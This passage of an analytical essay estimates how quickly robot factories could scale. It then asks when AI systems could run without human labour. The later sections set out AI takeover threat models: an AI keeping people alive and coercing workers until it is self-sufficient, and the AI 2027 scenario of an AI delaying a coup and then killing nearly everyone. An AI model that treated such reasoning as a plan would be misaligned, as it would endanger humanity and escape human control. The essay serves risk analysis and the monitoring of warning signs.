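| Robots and their computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume some of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

This calculation assumes that each robot costs $30,000. Bank of America put the parts of a Chinese-made humanoid at $35,000 in 2025, but Western pilot models cost $90,000–100,000 to make, according to Fortune (2026). If both the robots and the computing cost ten times as much, the 1.2 years in the second row would rise to 2.1. The computing cost is less certain than the robot cost because Binder based the amount of computing needed to replace a worker on an estimate of the human brain's computing power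 that spans four orders of magnitude.

These doubling times apply once the economy has the right mix of industries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how fast today's American economy could change without people's consumption falling. With realistic construction delays and saving rates, energy output takes about four to five years to double, and a little over two more to double again. Machinery output doubles within months because so little of it exists, but energy takes longer because power stations are expensive and the country already has many. Taking apart existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, since most of them are homes, shops and hospitals that people still need.

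Binder's estimate deserves the most weight of those published because it includes the suppliers' suppliers. The simple capital formula gives a similar answer, which is some reassurance. All of these estimates assume that robots can already do everything, so none of them predicts when growth would begin.

### Converting car factories

Before robots could build many factories, people could convert existing ones. Todd estimated in *How quickly could robots scale up?* how many robots the car industry could make, based on the weight of the cars it produces. The world builds about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. At 80 kilograms per robot, with half the capacity lost in conversion, that comes to over 800 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks that rate is possible in perhaps under five years.

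Weight is a poor basis for this estimate because a robot has far more joints per kilogram than a car. Floor space gives a much lower number. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, puts annual output per square foot at about 0.1 vehicles for car plants and 0.09 humanoids for RoboFab if it reached 60% of its target. The world's car plants would therefore have about 900 million square feet and could make about 80 million humanoids a year if they all switched from making cars. That is a tenth of Todd's figure, and it still depends on a target that RoboFab has not come close to reaching.

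A shortage of parts lowers the number much further at first. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with the number a humanoid needs. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful, but today's production of precision gears would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every other industry used none. Their count of about 12 million strain-wave gears a year is also some five times the output implied by the press estimate of what Tesla would need for a million robots. If the smaller figure is right, those gears would limit production to about 200,000 humanoids a year.

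Converting an existing factory saves time. Denain and Rivière found that an American car plant can be refitted in six to ten months, while a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries and six to nine months in China at best. Tesla started production at Fremont nine months after announcing that it would convert the lines there, which is within the range for refitting.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand for capable humanoids surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They assume that people run the expansion without help from robots. Bank of America, which did not assume such a surge, forecasts 1.2 million in 2030, just below their lowest figure.

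One estimate is that building ten million robots a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, or 8 to 24 hours of labour per robot. Agility's plan for RoboFab implies 100 hours per robot, which would mean 500,000 workers. Manufacturers could probably hire even that many people within a few years, so the supply of gears looks like the tighter limit.

### Wartime growth in output

Denain and Rivière also collected cases in which war suddenly increased demand for a complicated product. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year, before and after demand rose, and the doubling time that the later rate implies.

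| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Video-guided drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
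| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quickly could robots scale up?* suggested that a wartime effort could increase humanoid output tenfold each year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. Todd replied that the war industries had not quite managed that pace. At the synthetic rubber rate, the fastest in the table, the same increase would take seven and a half years.

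These cases support doubling times of under a year for one product, but not for a whole industrial base. The tank factories drew on existing steelworks, power stations and trained workers, and the United States did not have to double its mines every six months to supply them. Peacetime growth has been slower. Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each at times doubled about every two years, while the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

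### Mines, energy and chip plants

Fast growth would use up the best ore first, so each tonne of metal would need more machinery to extract. In Binder's model, this has little effect on growth because mining is a small part of the economy. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together these increases reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

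Oil is a bigger problem. Building enough plant for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves, and burning coal instead would do great damage to the climate. Switching entirely to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4. The solar figure is probably too low because, as a commenter pointed out and Binder agreed, four hours of storage can't provide reliable power.

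Other scarce inputs would limit growth later. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that raising the world's energy use a hundredfold with solar power would take 20 billion tonnes of copper, about three times all known and expected deposits. But a hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, which would leave time to use poorer ores or replace copper with aluminium.

Long building times are a stronger objection. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the economy more than doubles during a two-year project, so tying up money in the project is very costly. If the average wait between spending money on a building and using it were two years, Binder's growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 and the doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 years. Builders spend the money gradually, so the average wait is only about half the construction time, and a two-year wait corresponds to about four years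 of construction. The model therefore still predicts fast growth when mines and factories take several years to build.

The model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* handles the lack of a single type of machine less well. A reader argued in the comments that it might be impossible to double advanced chip production every year, however much investors spent. Binder answered that chip plants are a small share of the capital needed, so an economy could make up for long delays by starting more plants early, but conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the model's larger industries.

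That is a serious weakness. The tables record dollars, and a dollar of lithography equipment counts the same whether one company or a hundred can make it. Another commenter suggested that simpler chips would be much easier to scale up than those that need ASML's machines. This would help with motor controllers and sensors, but perhaps not with the computers that run the robots. The first one or two doublings might use chips diverted from phones and data centres. After that, chip plants seem to be the part of the supply chain most likely to hold growth below Binder's rates.

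### Demand and regulation

Factories normally expand because customers want more. One commenter asked who would be "buying a car every other day" in an economy that kept doubling. The first few doublings could go toward raising living standards. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings.

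Beyond that, the replies rely on rivalry between countries. If two countries start with equal output, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, then at Binder's growth rates the first has twice the output of the second after two years. It could use that output to make weapons. This gives governments a motive to keep building after consumers have all they want, but whether they would do so is a political question that can't be answered with a production model.

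Regulation could slow growth at any stage. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave permits out of their estimates and argue, much as Binder does, that a country that waived them would soon have most of the world's industry. This argument assumes that the country could get everything it needed to start, but for now it would have to import lithography tools from the Netherlands and probably magnets from China. Governments that control such exports could hold back a small country for years, though less easily once it made more of its own inputs. A few large economies acting together could therefore probably delay an industrial expansion much longer than the argument implies.

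### Unreliable robots and tasks left to people

In a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that a robot is not economical, however cheaply the factory can make it, if it has to go back for repair after a week because an elbow motor has worn out (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). He gives the example of Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but had not. In the labour formula, too, a short working life or heavy repairs can stop growth completely.

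Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable prototype to a fleet of 100 million to a billion robots. Growing from 1,000 robots to 100 million takes between 16 and 17 doublings, so this forecast implies that the fleet would double every 7 to 14 months. Lee therefore disagrees with the faster forecasts mainly about when a durable, capable robot will exist, rather than how fast production could grow afterwards.

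In some factories, robots may also be able to do all but a few tasks. In the 1980s General Motors tried to build a car-parts plant in Saginaw, Michigan, that would run without people. The robots confused car models and couldn't fit bumpers, and the company eventually closed the plant (The Economist, *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*).

Economists who study such "weak links" expect much slower growth. In a preliminary paper, Jones and Tonetti model an economy where machines take over more and more tasks but can't easily make up for a shortage of the remaining ones. In their model, automation raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, compared with a world where growth did not speed up. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, the same ceiling that applies to incomplete closure. This assumes workers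 freed from the other 19 tasks could learn the remaining one.

The two sides mostly disagree about how quickly automation will spread. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate that speed and call that estimate the weakest part of their results. If machines could do everything, economists' views would be closer to Binder's. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the relevant models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) and found that fully automated production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions.

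The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results depend on a "knife edge", because they require that doubling all inputs exactly doubles output. If output rises by even slightly less, growth eventually slows. That is correct, but the slowdown can take a long time. If doubling the plant raised output by only 87%, output per dollar of plant would take ten doublings to halve, and by then there would be about a thousand times as much plant. The objection rules out endless growth at a constant rate, but not an expansion large enough to transform the world.

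### Better designs and AI-directed workers

Most of these estimates assume that production methods stay the same, which biases them towards slower growth. Today's factories save on labour because people are expensive, and they use machines that last for decades because interest rates are low. In a robot economy, labour would be cheap and investments would need to pay back quickly.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates what would change if factories adapted. They could do without offices, canteens and driver's cabs, and use lighter machines that wear out sooner, since the economy would outgrow a machine built to last 30 years long before it wore out. They could also return to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers but less machinery per tonne than a modern one. That would be an advantage if robots were cheap. With all such changes, Binder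 puts the doubling time at four to eight months. The most certain saving comes from removing offices and similar facilities. It is much harder to know how flimsy a machine can be before it stops working well.

Construction delays limit these gains. Let a be the growth rate an industry would have if new plant worked immediately, and let d be the delay in years before it does. In a simplified version of Binder's model, the actual growth rate g satisfies

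g = a × e^(−g × d)

where e is about 2.718. With a equal to 2 and no delay, the industry doubles every 4.2 months. With a delay of one year, it takes 9.8 months. Making the plant twice as productive then shortens this only to 6.9 months, because most of the time goes on waiting. Below about a year, building faster matters as much as better machines.

AI could also speed up the early stages by directing human workers, before robots can do the work. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that workers wearing cameras and microphones could get step-by-step advice that doubles their productivity, that better management could triple the output of an average firm, and that people leaving office jobs could double the manual workforce. They round the combined gain to tenfold. A forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion* says this gain could come within a few years.

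That is probably too high. The best firms are productive partly because they have good workers and good machines, so the first two gains overlap. Extra workers also need machines and materials, so the capital limit applies again. A smaller gain would still be valuable, because people could help build the first power stations, gear factories and chip plants while the robots were few or unreliable.

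Experience should make robots and factories cheaper as well. From data on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. If the first three doublings took a year each, and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the total time would approach six years but never reach it, however many doublings followed. No physical industry could keep this up, because at some point the time needed to pour concrete, process a silicon wafer or ship ore would set a minimum doubling time. Growth would then settle at that pace until engineers found a different way to build.

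## Judging whether robot factories end AI's dependence on people

A robot industry doesn't have to double every year to matter in debates about AI risk. It only has to keep data centres running without human help. Some researchers fear that an AI system with goals of its own could one day kill or disable humanity. Robot factories enter that debate through a four-step argument:

1. AI runs on chips, which need electricity, cooling and buildings.
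2. People make, power and repair all of this hardware.
3. An AI that killed or disabled everyone would therefore soon stop working.
4. So an AI that aims to keep running has a reason to keep people alive and at work until robots can replace them.

If this is right, people have some protection as long as robots can't do their jobs, and plants like BotQ may eventually remove it. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an article from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines the point at which that protection would end. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, along with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra wrote that if AIs killed the last person before becoming self-sufficient, they would destroy themselves too.

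The first step is hard to dispute, because even if more efficient software could fit more copies of an AI onto existing chips for a while, the AI would still need some chips. It is much less certain how many people AI depends on, how soon it would fail without them, and whether this dependence would keep them safe.

### How many people AI needs

Nobody has counted the people whose work keeps AI running. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guessed that today's systems need tens of millions, and Lee did not object. Lee pointed out that these people are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there to do the 1% of the work that its machines can't. People also have to be on site to climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables or crawl under buildings to connect them.

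Suppose the true number is 50 million people, each working 2,000 hours a year. Replacing them would take 25 million robots if each supplied 4,000 useful hours a year. If each robot lasted five years, factories would have to build 5 million a year to maintain that fleet. Tesla's Fremont plant could supply a fifth of those at its full target of one million a year.

Waymo's driverless taxis show how a machine that seems to work alone can still need people. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, described remote staff who advise the cars, others who clean and charge them, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe. The requests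 piled up and stationary cars blocked the streets. Waymo then changed the software to let the cars make more decisions on their own, so engineers can reduce this kind of dependence once they have found it. But the cars needed the most help in unusual conditions, and machines would face very unusual conditions if humanity disappeared.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguished three levels of automation. An industry reaches "adequacy" when its machines could produce anything at all without people, even if output collapsed. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. No major industry has reached adequacy, because farms and factories would stop without people.

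The argument that AI depends on people stops working once robots are good enough to keep factories running. An AI that could tolerate a 95% fall in output would not have to wait until robots were as good as human workers. Outsiders might also not notice when robots became good enough, because no company would hand a factory over to machines that could barely run it.

### Surviving, maintaining and reproducing

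Cotra's definition requires AI to keep growing, but AI would not need to grow to outlast humanity. It might run on existing equipment or maintain a small set of machines.

| | What happens to the stock of machines | What robots must do | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving on stockpiles | It shrinks as parts fail | Swap parts and keep power and cooling running | Spares run out |
| Maintaining a base | It stays level | Also make every kind of replacement part, in small numbers | One part that no machine can make |
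| Reproducing a base | It grows | Also build mines, power stations and factories | Shortages of materials, energy or space |

Stockpiles of chips could last a long time. Suppose an AI inherits 10 million chips, needs only 100,000 of them to run, and loses 10% of the stock each year. It would have enough for about 44 years, or about 21 years if it lost 20% a year. Robots would probably run out sooner. A fleet of 10,000 that lost 20% a year would be down to about 1,000 after ten years, although robots in storage should last longer than robots at work. Power is a more immediate problem. A gas-fired station needs a steady supply of fuel. Solar panels can work for decades, but their batteries and electronics wear out earlier.

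"Soon" in the third step could therefore mean days if the power failed, or decades if robots could maintain a solar farm and a data centre. Today's humanoids could not do that, but it is a far smaller job than running a whole industrial base, and robots may be able to do it many years before they can make a chip.

Maintenance requires very little production but almost the full range of machines. In the same example, an AI that lost 10% of its 100,000 working chips each year would have to make 10,000 replacements. At 200 good chips per wafer, that is 50 wafers, less than two hours' output for a plant that finishes 20,000 wafers a month. The AI would still need the lithography tools, pure chemicals and spare parts of a large plant to make them. By the standards of NASA's 1980 study, a small base could easily meet the requirements for quantity and speed, but it would need nearly the same variety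 of parts. Older, simpler chips would reduce that variety, but the AI would run more slowly or use less capable models.

A small base could also run on unreliable robots. Lee said that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could get by with ones that broke down every week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. If each robot worked 100 hours a week and each repair took ten hours, repairs would use up a tenth of the robots' working time. No company would buy such a robot, but it would be good enough for an AI whose only goal was to stay switched on. Parts are again the difficulty, since a thousand repairs a week would use up a lot of motors and gears.

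An AI might not know how to run the machines, even if they were all intact. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. Restarting the plants could take the rest of humanity decades, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra answered that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work it out by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

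There is some evidence on each side. Turing Post described ASI-Bench, a set of sixty research projects in eleven sciences, on which AI systems' scores fell sharply once they no longer had a written procedure to follow. Factory repairs differ from research projects, but unwritten knowledge is a problem in both. In support of Cotra, OODA Loop reported Physical Intelligence's claim that its π0.7 model could direct robots through tasks they had never trained on, with coaching in plain language, though coaching helps less when the people who know the job are gone.

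An AI that ran on spare chips for 20 to 40 years would have a long time to learn. But it would practise on machines it couldn't yet replace, so a serious mistake with a lithography tool might be permanent. A cautious AI would prefer to learn while people were still there to help, which supports the dependence argument.

### Getting people to do the work

The fourth step gives an AI a reason to keep people working, but not to leave them in charge. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while people still did essential physical jobs. An AI could pay, persuade or threaten people to do them.

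An AI that still depended on people wouldn't necessarily need experts. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thought this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though he hoped people would refuse. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots, whereas Lee thought it would take at least millions of people. The number matters because tens of millions of workers would be hard to coerce and could go on strike, but an AI might find a few thousand who were willing to help it.

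Keeping workers alive would also protect only some of humanity. Fifty million workers are about 0.6% of the world's population. They would need farmers, doctors and builders, so an AI that depended on them would have to spare several times that number, but still far fewer than everyone.

AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, follows the dependence argument closely. In the version where companies keep racing, an AI called Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in late 2027 but holds back because people could still switch it off. The United States and China then set up zones with few regulations to speed up their military build-up. Investors provide trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs move there for high salaries. Agent-5 directs these workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they convert and build factories. By the end of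 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. Agent-5's successor kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, once robots can run the economy.

The robots in this scenario come from factories that governments and investors wanted for their own reasons, so the AI doesn't have to build an industry in secret. The AI's dependence on people delays the killings by about two and a half years. But the scenario puts humanity's last plausible chance of staying in control in December 2027, before the robot build-up begins.

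The scenario's million robots a month is about 1,000 times the rate at which companies sold full-size, AI-controlled humanoids in the first half of 2026. Reaching that rate by the end of 2028 would take about ten doublings, or one every three months. Wartime synthetic rubber production took five months to double. The comparison is slightly unfair because the scenario counts robots of all kinds and has a superintelligence managing the work, but the date looks much too early for any factory now open or under construction. A slower build-up would lengthen the period in which the AI needed people without changing the rest of the scenario.

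The argument also assumes that an AI aims to keep running and correctly judges how much it needs people. An AI that underestimated its need for furnace technicians could destroy itself along with everyone else. An AI with no interest in its own future would have no reason to wait until it could do without people, and neither would a person who used AI to build a weapon. Human labour is therefore a weak safeguard even while AI depends on it, and Cotra warns against delaying other safety measures until AI is obviously self-sufficient.

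### When forecasters expect self-sufficient AI

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In the debate, Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Much of this gap comes from a disagreement about why humanoids aren't yet useful. Cotra mainly blames their software. She expects AI to automate its own research within a few years and then to learn physical skills from far less data than it needs now, after which self-sufficiency would depend mostly on building enough robots. Lee puts more weight on the hardware, especially hands, battery life and the cost of repairs. The problems with Figure 02's forearm and Optimus's hands partly support Lee's view.

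Cotra also thinks AI might skip conventional robots and develop small, self-copying machines based on biology. Lee thought this could take decades. If it worked, humanoid factories would be irrelevant to whether AI still depends on people, and counting robots would give no warning of the change.

Rodney Brooks, who began building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and later sold thousands of robots with arms but no legs, predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla train their robots on videos of people's hands, but a video doesn't record what the fingers feel. He adds that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry.

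Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids. Some of his complaints are also out of date. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoids had shown no practical work and couldn't recharge themselves, but Figure 02 had already worked for BMW for months, and Figure 03 can recharge itself. His argument about touch holds up better, because the published factory results still include very little work that depends on touch.

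Even if Brooks is right about hands, AI might become self-sufficient without dexterous robots. Lee suggested that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. Forecasts about humanoids also usually concern profit. Scientific American contrasted Brooks's view that the first profitable deployment is more than ten years away with that of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who called it a "few-years-away problem". An AI that used robots to stay running wouldn't need them to make money, but somebody would have to build them first, and companies won't build millions of unprofitable robots.

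Others expect slow change even if the technology works. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that new hardware takes decades to spread. He saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and almost 40 years later Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that each stage between an invention and its widespread use has its own speed limit. Their later guide to AI as Normal Technology says that many of these limits lie outside the AI, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on technology from the mid-20th century despite the obvious drawbacks.

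Cotra doubts that such barriers would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because AI companies adopt new technology eagerly and face little regulation. That may be true of AI labs and chip designers, but it is less convincing for mines, power stations and magnet plants, which need permits and whose owners have no special reason to hurry. GXO's long wait for a return on its humanoids also fits a slower pace of adoption. But permits and business habits would constrain an AI only while people could enforce them. After a takeover, the remaining delays would be physical, such as construction times and worn-out tools.

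### Signs that the dependence is falling

Robots' acrobatics are a poor guide to whether AI still depends on people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves*, reported that industry executives consider videos of backflips misleading. The number of robots in use is more informative, but it doesn't show which human jobs have disappeared. According to The Next Web (2026), general-purpose software from the American company Skild AI runs on hundreds of robots in factories, data centres and logistics hubs. To judge whether AI needs fewer people, an observer would have to know what happens at those sites when a robot breaks.

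The signs below are more informative because each one concerns work that people still have to do.

| Sign | What would count as good evidence | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants run for months without staff | Nobody enters, even for repairs, cleaning or a change of model | FANUC's machine shops can run unattended through nights and weekends |
| Robots repair robots | They open, fix and retest failed units, and scrap few of them | Figure's software finds causes of faults; no humanoid maker has reported robots doing the repairs |
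| Machines make actuators from metal stock | The process includes grinding, hardening, winding and corrections when a batch goes wrong | Machines do many of the steps, but people set them up and correct them |
| Machines make machine tools | No one scrapes or adjusts the most accurate surfaces by hand | Skilled workers still do this on the best tools |
| Robots service chip plants | They replace a module in a lithography tool and realign it | ASML keeps engineers at or near its customers' plants |
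| Sites recover from blackouts alone | Power, cooling and production restart with no calls for help | Waymo's cars needed people in San Francisco's power cut |
| AI needs fewer people in total | Researchers publish dated counts for the whole supply chain | Cotra's guess of tens of millions |

Companies will probably report long unattended runs first, since running without staff saves money on wages. A stricter test would be to close a site to people and deliveries for six months, then record what stopped working and why. The recovery test is also valuable because it covers faults nobody planned for.

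Cotra would count any automation that takes over human tasks in the supply chain as evidence that AI is becoming less dependent on people, and would also like to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving. Lee pays most attention to the number, cost and repairability of humanoids. He expects specialised machines to do 95–99% of many jobs and people to do the rest, which could raise output enormously without making AI independent of people. If humanoids became common in that remaining work, he would take self-sufficient AI much more seriously. Lee is probably right that the remaining work matters most, but a wheeled machine with two good arms could do much of it too, so the number of humanoids alone could be misleading.

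Another sign that AI was becoming less dependent on people would be if it could talk an untrained person through repairing a lithography tool, with no robot involved. It would still need human hands, but it would no longer need the few thousand specialists who are now the hardest people to replace.
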